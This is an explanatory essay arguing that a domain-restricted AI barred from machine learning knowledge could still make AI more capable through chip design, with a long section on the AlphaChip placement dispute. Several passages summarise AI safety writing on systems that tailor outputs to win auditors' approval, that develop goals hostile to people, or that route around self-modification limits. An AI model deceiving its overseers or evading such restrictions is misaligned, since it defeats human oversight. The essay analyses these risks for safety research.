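# Semiconductor and hardware research as an indirect route to more capable AI

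## Restricted AI systems and the hardware they run on

An AI system can make other AI systems more capable by improving either their learning algorithms or the hardware they run on, which includes chips, the materials and tools used to make them, and the supply of electricity and cooling. The hardware route requires no change to any learning algorithm. It matters most for AI safety proposals that would confine a powerful system to subjects such as physics, chemistry and engineering, on the theory that a system without knowledge of people, and perhaps of AI, is less dangerous. Designing and making chips depends on those same subjects, so a system that kept to every restriction might still increase the computing power available to unrestricted AI systems.

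### Confining a system to the physical sciences

A domain-restricted system is an AI system whose developers confine its training data, tasks or outputs to chosen fields, here the physical sciences and engineering. AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, is restricted in all three ways because it learned from protein sequences and structures and produces only structures. A general chatbot that a company reserves for chemistry questions is restricted only in its tasks, and it retains what it learned from the web about people, politics and programming.

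Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) note in *On the creation of narrow AI* that small models for narrow fields could be valuable for efficiency as well as safety. The safety argument is older and concerns what AI systems learn about people. Most methods for getting an AI system to do what its users want give it information about human preferences, through ratings, approval or examples to imitate. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) call the resulting representations of human judgement and behaviour "human models" and ask researchers to put more effort into systems that lack them.

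Kumar and Garrabrant worry mainly about audits. Suppose a city wants an AI system to design its mass transit network. Engineers first run the system on invented city data, and the plans look good. If the system models transit well but does not model human judgement, their impression is fair evidence that the plans are good, because the system had no way to aim for their approval. If the system also has an accurate model of what planners approve of, it may have fitted the plans to the planners, and their approval is then much weaker evidence. In information theory terms, human models raise the mutual information between the system's outputs and the people checking them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who revises from past papers, where a higher score is weaker evidence of knowledge of the subject. Removing human models does not entirely solve the problem, because engineers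 who reject a strange design and then debug the system still push later versions towards designs that pass inspection. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker, since it acts between versions of the system and not within each computation.

Bugs are the other large concern. A bug that reverses the sign of an objective about solving puzzles makes a system bad at puzzles, but the same bug in an objective about human welfare could be far worse. A psychological model of people also helps a system find what its overseers will overlook, and if a system faithfully holds human values, outside parties can threaten what it values. More speculatively, a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop goal-seeking parts of its own. Kumar and Garrabrant think the added risk from goal-seeking parts is small.

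These arguments rest on thought experiments, and the paper does not present them as decisive. It also describes what a developer gives up by restricting a system this way. It is hard to specify a useful task without drawing on human preferences, and even abstract puzzles reveal something about whoever wrote them. A superb theorem prover, or a machine that could build objects atom by atom, would not by itself lead to a good future. Oversight is also harder, because people who correct a system's reasoning step by step are teaching it how people judge reasoning.

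The case for audits fits hardware better than transit. How good a transit network is depends partly on human preferences, because commuters have to live with it. In hardware, instruments can measure whether a transistor switches at a given voltage or whether a processor uses less energy to finish a test program. Chip research is therefore well suited to a domain-restricted system.

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, turned the idea into a short proposal called STEM AI. Developers train a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They then use transparency tools, which work out what a neural network represents from its internal activity, to check that the model is not reasoning about anything else. Restricted data alone may not be enough, because Hubinger expects that the best possible STEM AI, in the limit, would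 develop goals at odds with people. The hope is that developers can catch such goals in practice, and that this is easier when the AI does not model humans. Even if the check works, a model that reasons only about the permitted subjects could create a second model that reasons about other things. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from running any internal search for ways to achieve an objective, or allowing only "myopic" search, which judges an output by a fixed standard and ignores its later consequences.

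Hubinger suggests that a restricted AI system working on protein folding or nanotechnology could bring larger economic gains than any other form of advanced AI. But a system that cannot think about people cannot help align later systems with them, and Hubinger also objects that its inventions might make advanced AI easier to build.

### Withholding knowledge of machine learning

STEM AI does not exclude machine learning, which is itself a branch of engineering and applied mathematics. A developer who wants the model to be unable to improve AI needs a further rule, the machine learning exclusion, under which a domain-restricted system receives no knowledge of how people build or train AI systems. This rule is meant to block recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs a better version of itself, which then designs a better one again.

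Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a similar AI, whose designers prevent it from modelling minds, human or artificial, in more detail than an approved list allows. One of the five stated aims is to make self-improvement "somewhat less accessible". A companion entry, Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, says such a system would understand the material world very well, potentially well enough to invent nanotechnology. In a comment under the first entry, a reader doubts that anybody would give up so much ability for safety.

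An earlier proposal restricts what an AI knows but leaves its ability to learn intact. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) proposes that developers compress a powerful AI into the smallest program that can still learn anything (MDL stands for minimum description length), then teach each copy one audited subject. Drexler calls this control over inputs "knowledge metering". The specialists it might produce include theorem provers, designers of hypersonic aircraft and computer architects, so the proposal treats an AI that designs computers as a low-risk tool. The compressed learner can also still improve itself recursively, at least until developers remove that capacity from the finished specialist. Any knowledge it must retain presumably lies in the formal sciences, where Drexler includes computer science and statistics, so the proposal falls well short of excluding machine learning.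 Drexler gives two warnings that apply to any such scheme: a system may infer what its teachers left out, and specialists that are safe individually may be risky in combination.

The most direct way for a developer to enforce the exclusion is to filter the training data, and the best evidence for this method comes from biology. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed documents containing proxies for knowledge useful in biological attacks. They flagged suspicious documents with a list of keywords, then judged the flagged ones with a small classifier. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train the model. According to a later survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the filtered models, with 6.9 billion parameters, did not acquire the targeted knowledge, and the capability was hard to bring out through hostile retraining. The survey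 also covers a follow-up by Rathi and Radford that filtered individual tokens, the word fragments a language model reads, instead of whole documents. Token filtering did less damage to wanted abilities and worked better as models grew.

*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closest to testing a filter for AI itself. Its keyword filter, designed to remove text that discusses AI systems, flagged 9.30 per cent of the main training data. Models trained on the remainder scored about as well on general benchmarks, an encouraging sign that such filtering does little harm to general ability. But the study examined how talk about AI affects a model's alignment, so it does not show whether a filtered model could still do machine learning research, and it describes a filter this crude as probably unsuitable for commercial training. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*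 rates data filtering in general as potentially powerful but expensive to test and prone to error. A filter can remove papers on neural networks, but machine learning also relies on linear algebra, statistics and optimisation, which cannot be removed without ruining the model's knowledge of physics.

### How a chip comes to exist

Compute is the amount of calculation available to train or run AI. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Most compute for AI comes from accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic AI systems use most, chiefly multiplying large tables of numbers. Familiar examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs).

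*The Semiconductor Ecosystem* (Blank, 2022) compares chip making to book printing. A writer's word processor corresponds to electronic design automation (EDA), the software engineers use to design, lay out and check chips. The printing works corresponds to the fabrication plant, or fab, which buys silicon, chemicals and gases as a printer buys paper and ink. Different companies do most of these jobs, and no company or country can currently do all of them for every kind of chip, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS.

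Work begins with the architecture. Architects at a chip designer such as Nvidia, AMD or Google decide how many arithmetic units the chip will have, how much memory will sit beside them and how data will move between the two. They design for a workload, meaning the programs the chip will run, described by their operations, data sizes and memory traffic. A better architecture completes more of that workload per joule and per square millimetre of silicon.

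Logic designers, usually at the same firm, then use a specialised language such as Verilog to describe what the chip does at each tick of its clock. EDA tools from suppliers such as Synopsys and Cadence convert this text into a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Better logic has no errors, uses fewer gates and can run at a higher clock speed.

In the next step, placement and routing, physical design engineers use EDA software to position every gate and memory block on the silicon and to draw the interconnect, the metal wiring that joins them. An advanced chip has billions of transistors and many layers of wire, so nobody can do this by hand. In a better layout, the wires are shorter, signals arrive on time, and the chip uses less area and power.

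A mask shop, which may belong to the fab or to a specialist supplier, turns the finished layout into a set of stencils called masks. Samsung's *A short introduction to semiconductor fabrication* describes how a beam of electrons copies the design onto a plate of ultra-pure quartz. Accuracy and freedom from defects matter most, because the fab will print any flaw in a mask repeatedly.

TSMC, Samsung and Intel own the most advanced fabs. A fab starts with a wafer, a polished slice of very pure silicon. In lithography, engineers coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film and use a machine to project the mask's pattern onto it. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines used for the finest patterns. Better lithography prints smaller features, aligns each layer more precisely with the one below and processes more wafers an hour.

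Lithography marks out a pattern, which process engineers at the fab then build using machines from firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Deposition lays down thin films of conducting, insulating or semiconducting material, and etching removes the unwanted parts with a liquid or a gas. ASML's *6 crucial steps in semiconductor manufacturing* lists a further step, ionization, in which the fab fires charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts. The fab repeats the cycle for each layer. Better deposition and etching produce more uniform films, cleaner edges and a higher yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work). Fabs also introduce new materials for transistors and wiring at this stage.

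Packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor cut up the wafer, mount the working chips and connect them to memory. TSMC does this itself for many accelerators. A better package carries more data per second between processor and memory and lets heat out faster. The whole production process takes four to six months and has more than 500 stages, according to CSIS.

Finally, server makers fit the accelerators into racks, and cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon install the racks in data centres with networking, electricity and cooling. A better installation delivers more of the site's power to the chips and leaves them idle less of the time.

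### Two identities

Engineers usually measure hardware progress by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) they get per dollar and per joule of energy. One measure can improve without the other. A higher yield makes each working chip cheaper without changing the energy it uses, while a transistor that switches at a lower voltage saves energy but may well cost more.

Hardware is only half of what determines how far a training run gets. Effective compute brings in the other half:

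effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Algorithmic efficiency is the FLOP a reference method needs to reach some level of performance, divided by the FLOP the current method needs. If a new method reaches the same level with half the FLOP, its efficiency is 2, and a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 2 × 10²⁵, the same as doubling the physical compute under the old method. A machine learning exclusion affects algorithmic efficiency but not physical compute. However, some methods show their advantage only in large training runs, so measured efficiency depends partly on how much hardware is available.

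Physical compute is a rate of calculation multiplied by time. For a data centre the rate is:

computing rate = site power ÷ PUE × FLOP per joule × utilisation

Site power is measured in watts, or joules per second. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the data centre's total power divided by the power that reaches its computing equipment, so dividing site power by PUE gives the equipment's power. Multiplying that by FLOP per joule gives the peak rate of calculation. Utilisation is the fraction of that peak the chips achieve on a real job. It is below one mainly because arithmetic units are idle until data arrives from memory or other chips.

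As an illustration in round numbers, a 100-megawatt site with a PUE of 1.25, equipment that yields 10¹² FLOP per joule and a utilisation of 40 per cent runs at 3.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, or about 2.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 100 days. Equipment with twice the FLOP per joule would double that total on the same electricity. Faster links between the chips could also raise the total, by a quarter if they lifted utilisation from 40 to 50 per cent.

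## The argument that hardware research bypasses a machine learning exclusion

The argument that hardware research gets round a machine learning exclusion has five premises:

1. A system without knowledge of machine learning can still improve chips, materials or power supply.
2. Those improvements turn into running compute soon enough to matter.
3. More compute raises AI capability even if nobody changes the learning algorithms.
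4. The added compute reaches AI systems that pose a risk.
5. Developers cannot widen the exclusion to cover hardware without losing most of the system's use.

If premises 1 to 4 are true, a domain-restricted system can obey every rule and still make dangerous AI more capable. Premise 5 rules out the obvious remedy of forbidding hardware research as well. Premises 1, 2 and 5 depend on the details of chips, factories and physics. The questions of what more compute makes possible and who gets it are much the same for any hardware advance, whether a better chip layout or a cheaper source of power.

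### What ten times the compute buys

The cleanest test compares models that differ in training compute and in little else. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single capability scale by fitting their scores on 38 benchmarks together. OpenAI's GPT-4 of March 2023 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5, in its "high" setting, scores 2.65. They then examined three families of Meta's Llama models. The models within a family share a training recipe (the same algorithms and data), and to each family they fitted a straight line:

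capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here b is the quality of the algorithms, and k is the capability gained each time compute grows by a factor of e, about 2.7. The average k was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds 0.168 × ln 10, or about 0.39 units. That is a little over a third of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The best models have been improving by 0.55 units a year, so it is also roughly eight months of progress. Ho and colleagues also convert the scale into time horizons, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete at a given success rate. By their formula, a gain of 0.39 units lengthens the time horizon about fourfold.

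These numbers are rough. Each family had only four models, and k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, so the gain from ten times the compute could be anywhere from 0.28 to 0.46 units. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a steeper slope in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They assume that each e-fold increase in compute adds about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a rescaled and regularly updated version of the same measure, so ten times the compute adds about 15 points. GPT-4 scores about 126 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, so 15 points is about three-fifths of the gap. Together, the two sources suggest that ten times the compute provides between a quarter and three-fifths of the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, without any improvement in algorithms.

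A bigger training run also needs more data. Under the widely used "Chinchilla" rule, developers increase model size and training data in equal proportion, so ten times the compute requires about 3.2 times the data. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, cites an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Simulations and the outputs of AI models may fill the gap, and producing them also takes compute. The premise still holds, but the measured slope assumes that developers can keep finding data.

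### Better algorithms may need bigger computers

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10 per cent of its research compute on final training runs in 2024 and the rest on experiments. Extra hardware might therefore speed up algorithmic research as well, even if the system that designed it has no knowledge of algorithms.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, offer some support for this. An earlier estimate was that better algorithms had cut the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of this gain, Gundlach and colleagues took a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, and reversed its improvements one at a time. Most of the changes each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor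 of two. All of them together, including the switch from an older type of network called an LSTM, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, well short of the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a loose performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a stricter one. Extrapolating to 2023 training runs of about 10²² FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 352-fold advantage. A better division of compute between model size and data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the better division of compute make up 88 per cent of the 3,360-fold gain that the team could account for.

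That extrapolates a long way from scaling experiments whose largest network had 29 million parameters, and a small error in the LSTM's measured slope becomes a large one at 2023 scale. The two changes still made up most of the gain, however, when the team varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent. The study also covers no methods after 2023. By contrast, Genewein and colleagues attribute past efficiency gains largely to the accumulation of many small changes.

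Even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, it would be a mistake to add their 352-fold gain to the benefit of ten times the compute, because the Llama models are Transformers and their slope already includes whatever Transformers gain from scale. Cheap compute also makes researchers more likely to discover methods whose advantage appears only in large runs, since these methods look unremarkable in small experiments. Conversely, Gundlach and colleagues argue that limits on energy, chip supply or permitted compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

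Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, turn a similar idea into a formal model in which investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. They derive that growth in time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute. Using OpenAI's projection of its own compute, they find that in one case AI systems that complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability would arrive seven years later than a simple extension of the trend implies. But they assume that software alone cannot produce runaway improvement, so their model cannot show that algorithms depend on hardware as much as they assume.

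### Where the added compute goes

Suppose a restricted system designs a chip that performs twice as many FLOP per joule. The system's developer might then run the same system on the new chips. It would know no more about machine learning, but it could answer faster, work longer on each problem or run in more copies. Genewein and colleagues point out that extra copies do not make an individual model more intelligent, though a large organisation of copies could be much more capable than any one of them.

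Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI whose advantage over other systems might come from running on a very large cluster of computers. Its builders use only algorithms that people understand, keep the AI from modifying itself and continuously monitor the problems it works on. The entry's example is an AI that works out protein folding and builds nanotechnology on Google's or Amazon's machines. Because such an AI can't modify itself, better hardware would be one of the main ways left to make it stronger. The entry warns that builders need more than good intentions, because an AI may find substitutes for rewriting itself, just as people built calculators because they couldn't alter how their brains do arithmetic. A chip that an AI designed for its own cluster would be a similar substitute.

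The developer might instead use the new chips to train a larger successor under the same exclusion. The slope measured on Llama models then applies more directly, and a successor that is better at physics may design a still better chip. It may also be better at inferring the excluded material, which was one of Drexler's warnings about restricting what a system learns.

Other companies might also buy the chips for systems with no restrictions, and this is where the argument is strongest. The limits on a chip's designer don't apply to the systems that run on the chip. An accelerator can run a general chatbot as readily as a physics model. Hubinger raises a general version of this worry about STEM AI, the only one of the 11 proposals that cannot contribute to alignment research. Its inventions could make advanced AI much easier to build without making it more likely to be aligned.

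Hubinger considers two ways to reduce the problem. Developers could use the system to work on inventions that might help alignment, such as whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain in software), though Hubinger thinks it is quite unclear whether this would work. Or the inventions could give their owner a large enough lead to invest heavily in aligning other kinds of AI. The second approach suits hardware poorly if the owner sells its chips, because each sale gives away part of the lead.

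A developer could keep a chip design to itself, but that would not protect anyone from the developer's own unrestricted systems. Google, for example, both designs accelerators and trains general models. The claim that new compute reaches risky systems is based on how the industry works today, and no experiment has tested it. It might no longer hold if a developer or government controlled who could use the chips.

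### Whether this counts as self-improvement

People complete the loop in each of these cases by ordering the masks, running the fab, installing the racks and deciding what to train. Cunningham and colleagues note that writers use "recursive self-improvement" inconsistently. Some apply it to any technology that contributes to its own improvement, which could cover almost every technology in history. Others reserve it for a technology that has fully automated its own improvement. A restricted system that helps design its successor's chips meets only the looser definition.

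Genewein and colleagues include chip designs and manufacturing processes in recursive self-improvement. They use "self" in a "purely structural way", meaning that the process feeds back into itself, whoever carries out the steps. The successor fits that description, but a chatbot at another company fits it only if its work somehow returns to the restricted system. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry sees no meaningful distinction between self-modification and AI systems designing AI systems. "AI-assisted hardware improvement" would be a more accurate name for all of these cases. The wording matters because a developer could truthfully promise that its system cannot improve itself while the chips it designs make other AI more capable.

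Such a loop can run even if algorithmic efficiency stays fixed. In one model from Cunningham and colleagues, more capable AI raises economic output, the output pays for more training compute, and the compute makes AI more capable. The model concerns buying more chips, but better chips would also strengthen the link between spending and compute. How strong the whole loop is is a separate question.

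*Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) gives a theoretical reason to take hardware seriously. It responds to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who modelled the rate at which an AI's intelligence grows as the effort put into improving it divided by its resistance to improvement. If the AI contributes effort in proportion to its intelligence and resistance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall shows that if resistance also rises in proportion to intelligence, growth becomes linear.

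Benthall then treats intelligence as prediction by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising the probability of a hypothesis when new data arrive. A predictor can improve the accuracy of its calculation, its speed, its starting beliefs or its data. Accuracy cannot exceed that of a perfect calculation, hardware limits speed, and there is no intelligent way to choose starting beliefs before seeing any data. To predict better, an AI would therefore mainly need faster hardware and better data, both of which must come from the outside world. Benthall concludes that fears of an intelligence explosion are misplaced.

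The same reasoning is less comforting for a machine learning exclusion, because the rule blocks improvements to algorithms, which Benthall considers tightly limited, and leaves hardware open. But current algorithms could still be far below that limit. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about sixfold a year, with a range from no change to fiftyfold. If the true rate is anywhere near sixfold, the exclusion still blocks a great deal of progress.

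### Slow, visible, shared and already under way

A sceptic can accept that compute raises capability and still doubt that a restricted system would add much. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware has raised compute per dollar about 1.5 times a year for six decades. Over the last decade, investment in AI hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year and algorithmic efficiency about 3 times a year, so hardware progress is the smallest of the three contributions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, an invention that instantly doubled FLOP per dollar would bring the next generation of training runs forward by only about five months. In practice, the doubling would take longer, because factories take time to build and new chips take months to make.

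Hardware is also harder to hide than software. A company can keep an algorithmic trick secret, but a new kind of chip needs a fab, suppliers and usually customers, and rivals can buy one and measure it. Selling chips widely makes it less likely that a single developer will pull far ahead. These are good reasons to expect fewer surprises, but wide sale also supplies compute to systems that pose a risk. And if Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, the same chips would help the largest developers most.

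The point that compute is growing anyway depends on rising spending, and investment cannot multiply by 2.5 every year indefinitely. If budgets levelled off, the compute that a year's budget buys would grow only through better hardware. At 1.5 times a year, it would double in about 20 months. A restricted system that raised the rate to 2 times a year would cut the doubling time to 12 months.

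## Chip layout by reinforcement learning

Google uses an AI system, AlphaChip, to lay out parts of the chips on which it trains its AI models. AlphaChip does macro placement, deciding where a chip's largest components (mostly memories) go on the silicon. Its inputs are the sizes of the components and the connections between them, and include nothing about machine learning. It therefore directly tests the first premise, that a system without such knowledge can still improve chips. Google reports that AlphaChip produces better layouts than Google's own engineers, but outside researchers who ran the published code found that older methods usually did better than AlphaChip.

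### Placement as a game

*A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie et al., 2021), published in *Nature*, describes the method. Engineers divide a chip into dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a group of arithmetic units, and lay out each block separately. AlphaChip starts from a block's netlist, a graph whose nodes are the block's components and whose edges are the wires between them. A TPU block contains up to a few hundred macros (large components) and millions of standard cells (single logic gates). Ordinary software first groups the gates into a few thousand clusters and divides the block's area into a grid, on average about 30 rows by 30 columns.

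AlphaChip learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Each layout is one game:

1. The program takes the macros in order of size, largest first.
2. A mask rules out every grid cell where the next macro would overlap another or push the local density above 60 per cent.
3. A neural network gives each remaining cell a probability, and the program draws a cell at random from those probabilities. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until every macro has a place.
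4. An older algorithm places the clusters of gates. It treats connections as springs that pull components together, and makes overlapping components repel each other.
5. The program scores the finished layout and adjusts the network.

Every move except the last earns zero. The last earns:

reward = −wire length − 0.01 × congestion − 0.01 × density

All three terms are estimates. Commercial design software can measure a layout's real speed and power, but it may need up to 72 hours for one layout, and training takes tens of thousands of layouts. For wire length, AlphaChip draws the smallest rectangle around everything that a net (one set of connected points) joins, and adds the rectangle's width to its height:

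length of a net = (max x − min x + 1) + (max y − min y + 1)

Here x and y are grid positions. Congestion measures how full the wiring channels are in the most crowded tenth of the grid, and density measures how tightly the components are packed.

To process the netlist, part of the network keeps a list of numbers for each component, starting with its type, size, position and connections. For each connection, it computes another list from those of the two connected components, then updates each component's list with the average of its connections' lists. After several rounds, a component's list reflects its neighbours and their neighbours. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained this part to predict the rewards of 10,000 finished layouts, so that it learned which features of a netlist matter before the network placed any components.

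AlphaChip learns from earlier chips, whereas most layout programs start afresh on each one. Its developers pre-trained it on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours, then fine-tuned it on each new block for up to six hours. Pre-training on 20 blocks gave better layouts than pre-training on five or two. On Ariane, an open-source processor, the pre-trained network reached a good layout more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch.

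### A layout small enough to check by hand

A small example has a grid of four columns and four rows, three memories (A, B and C) and one cluster of logic gates (D). One net joins A to B, another A to C, a third A to D, and a fourth joins B, C and D. Each component fills half a cell, so under the 60 per cent limit no two can share a cell. There are 16 × 15 × 14 = 3,360 ways to place the three memories.

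Suppose that in its first game AlphaChip puts A in column 1, row 1, B in column 4, row 4, and C in column 4, row 1. The springs then pull D to column 3, row 2. The rectangle around A and B is four cells wide and four high, so that net has length 8. The other three nets have lengths 5, 5 and 6, so the total is 24.

In a second game, the agent puts A at column 2, row 2, with B to its right and C above it, and D completes the square. In a third, C, A and B are side by side in row 2, with D above A. In this example, wires run horizontally first and then vertically, every border between two cells has room for four wires, and congestion is measured only at the busiest border.

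| Layout | A–B | A–C | A–D | B–C–D | Total wire | Busiest border | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | 8 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 24 | 3 of 4 | −24.0125 |
| Square | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 14 | 2 of 4 | −14.0100 |
| Row | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 14 | 1 of 4 | −14.0075 |

The reward for the row is −14 − 0.01 × 0.25 − 0.01 × 0.5. The last term uses 0.5 because the fullest cell is half full. The square and the row both use 14 units of wire, the least possible, but the row has less congestion. Training makes the moves that produced these two layouts more likely and the moves that produced the scattered layout less likely. The real program rescales wire length, so congestion and density affect the reward more than they do here.

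A computer could check all 3,360 layouts. But 1,000 clusters on a grid of 1,000 cells can be arranged in more than 10²⁵⁰⁰ ways, so some kind of guided search is necessary.

### Google's results

Mirhoseini and colleagues tested AlphaChip on five TPU blocks that were not in its training data. They compared its layouts with those Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with the output of RePlAce, an academic program. Commercial software then placed the gates and measured the results.

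Across the five blocks, AlphaChip's layouts used 2.8 per cent less wire and 3.8 per cent less power than the engineers' layouts, with one block accounting for most of the power saving. AlphaChip used slightly more wire than the engineers on two blocks and slightly more power on two. RePlAce used the least wire overall, at 191 metres against AlphaChip's 196, but three of its five layouts were unusable because signals would arrive too late or wires would not fit. Mirhoseini and colleagues concluded that AlphaChip produces layouts "superior or comparable" to human ones in under six hours, while engineers take months. By these measurements, AlphaChip's layouts were comparable to the engineers' on most blocks and clearly superior on one.

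In 2024 Google published an addendum to the *Nature* paper and released a checkpoint, a copy of the network already trained on 20 TPU blocks. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* calls AlphaChip's layouts "superhuman" and describes their use in three generations of TPU. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) reports 10 layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium, the sixth generation. Seven more went into Axion, a general-purpose processor. Google also reports that the average reduction in wire length compared with its own engineers' layouts grew with each TPU generation. Outside Google, the Taiwanese chip designer MediaTek has extended the method for its most advanced chips, including Dimensity phone processors, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip*.

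Production use shows that the layouts work. Goldie and colleagues add that Google would be unlikely to use inferior layouts in a multi-billion-dollar project just to make a research paper look good, and that they needed a long time to win the TPU team's trust. But a layout can be better than one by the in-house engineers and still be worse than one made with commercial software, and the dispute is mostly about the comparison with commercial software.

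### The case against AlphaChip

In *The False Dawn* (2023), Igor Markov, a specialist in chip layout, sets out the main criticisms of the original paper. He objects that its main results cover only five secret blocks and that there is no account of how hard the human designers tried. He adds that the six-hour figure leaves out pre-training, and that the paper claims better timing even though the reward ignores timing.

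Markov also thinks the method's design is weak. AlphaChip places one macro at a time and cannot go back to move an earlier one. Simulated annealing, a technique from the 1980s, can keep moving macros because it starts from a complete layout and tries random swaps and shifts. It keeps every improvement, and to avoid getting stuck it also accepts some changes that make the layout worse, though less often as the search goes on. Markov argues that AlphaChip's coarse grid also hurts it, because the grid pushes small macros apart and lengthens the wires between them. RePlAce has no such grid, and Markov argues that the *Nature* comparison put it at a disadvantage by running it on clusters of gates, when its developers had built it for millions of separate components.

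Markov's evidence comes partly from *Stronger Baselines*, an unpublished study by a second team at Google and outside co-authors. They tested the method on 17 public IBM circuits from 2004. On one of them, AlphaChip's layout had 60 per cent more wire than RePlAce's. Goldie and colleagues reply that Markov did not disclose that he co-wrote the study, and that a Google committee refused to publish it because the experiments did not support the conclusions. They also say that one-line scripts produced much better results from their method than the study reported.

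The other main source is a replication by Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego. Google's released code contained two parts that outsiders could run but not read, so the team reconstructed them. The team then tested the code on open processor designs and found that simulated annealing and a commercial tool from Cadence generally did better. Both were also faster, with Google's code taking 32 hours, simulated annealing 12.5 hours and the Cadence tool three minutes, according to Markov's figures in *Updates Spark Uproar* (Communications of the ACM).

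People on both sides have a stake in the outcome. Andrew Kahng, a senior member of the San Diego team, helped create RePlAce, reviewed the *Nature* paper and supervised Markov's doctorate. Markov has worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean are defending their own invention. Markov alleged research misconduct, which all three deny. They say *Nature* opened a second review in 2023 and closed it in 2024 with an addendum, having found little to correct.

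### Google's reply and the second test

Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego team never tested their method as they had described it. Four objections matter most:

- The team did no pre-training, which Goldie and colleagues compare to judging the Go program AlphaGo by a version that has never seen a game of Go.
- It used 26 programs to play practice games where the *Nature* experiments used 512, and eight GPUs where they used 16.
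- It stopped training too early. On all four designs with published training curves, the network was still improving or had gone off course.
- It used 45-nanometre and 12-nanometre processes (manufacturing generations much older than the TPU's), in which wires get crowded in different ways.

They also object to the commercial comparison because the tool's workings are secret and, they say, it came out years after their method, so it might be partly based on it. They report their own blind test from May 2020, on 20 TPU blocks. For each block, the engineer responsible ranked anonymous layouts by their final measurements, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool by 13 blocks to 4, with 3 ties, and another by 15 to 1, with 4 ties.

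Cheng and colleagues responded with *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, which a journal accepted in December 2025. This time they started from Google's pre-trained checkpoint. They ran 256 game-playing programs, doubled the recommended training length and repeated runs that failed on the larger designs. They kept to eight GPUs, citing a 2022 paper by Google researchers that recommends the batch size this set-up allows. They also added two 7-nanometre tests, one on an academic model of such a process and one on Google's only public test block, a version of Ariane.

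Three processor designs in three manufacturing processes gave nine main tests. The Cadence tool produced the shortest wiring in eight of them. Simulated annealing beat the pre-trained AlphaChip on wire length in seven, though AlphaChip did better on overall timing in most. On the six tests with larger designs, human experts from IBM, ETH Zurich and San Diego beat AlphaChip on the final measurements in five, and spent less than 12 hours on each design. The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor, in the 45-nanometre process show how far apart the methods can be:

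| Method | Wire (m) | Power (W) | Estimated cost | Time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 33.2 | 4.57 | 0.970 | 64 |
| Simulated annealing | 28.9 | 4.51 | 0.878 | 11 |
| RePlAce | 26.9 | 4.49 | 1.151 | 0.3 |
| Cadence tool | 23.1 | 4.43 | 1.024 | 0.3 |
| Human experts | 25.9 | 4.47 | 1.263 | under 12 |

"Estimated cost" is the reward with its sign reversed, so lower is better. The human layout has the highest estimated cost of the five but the second-shortest wiring. Much of this mismatch comes from the weights. In these experiments congestion and density each had a weight of 0.5, and wire length contributed only 0.066 of AlphaChip's estimated cost of 0.970. A program can therefore lower its estimated cost a good deal by spreading components out, even if that makes the wires longer.

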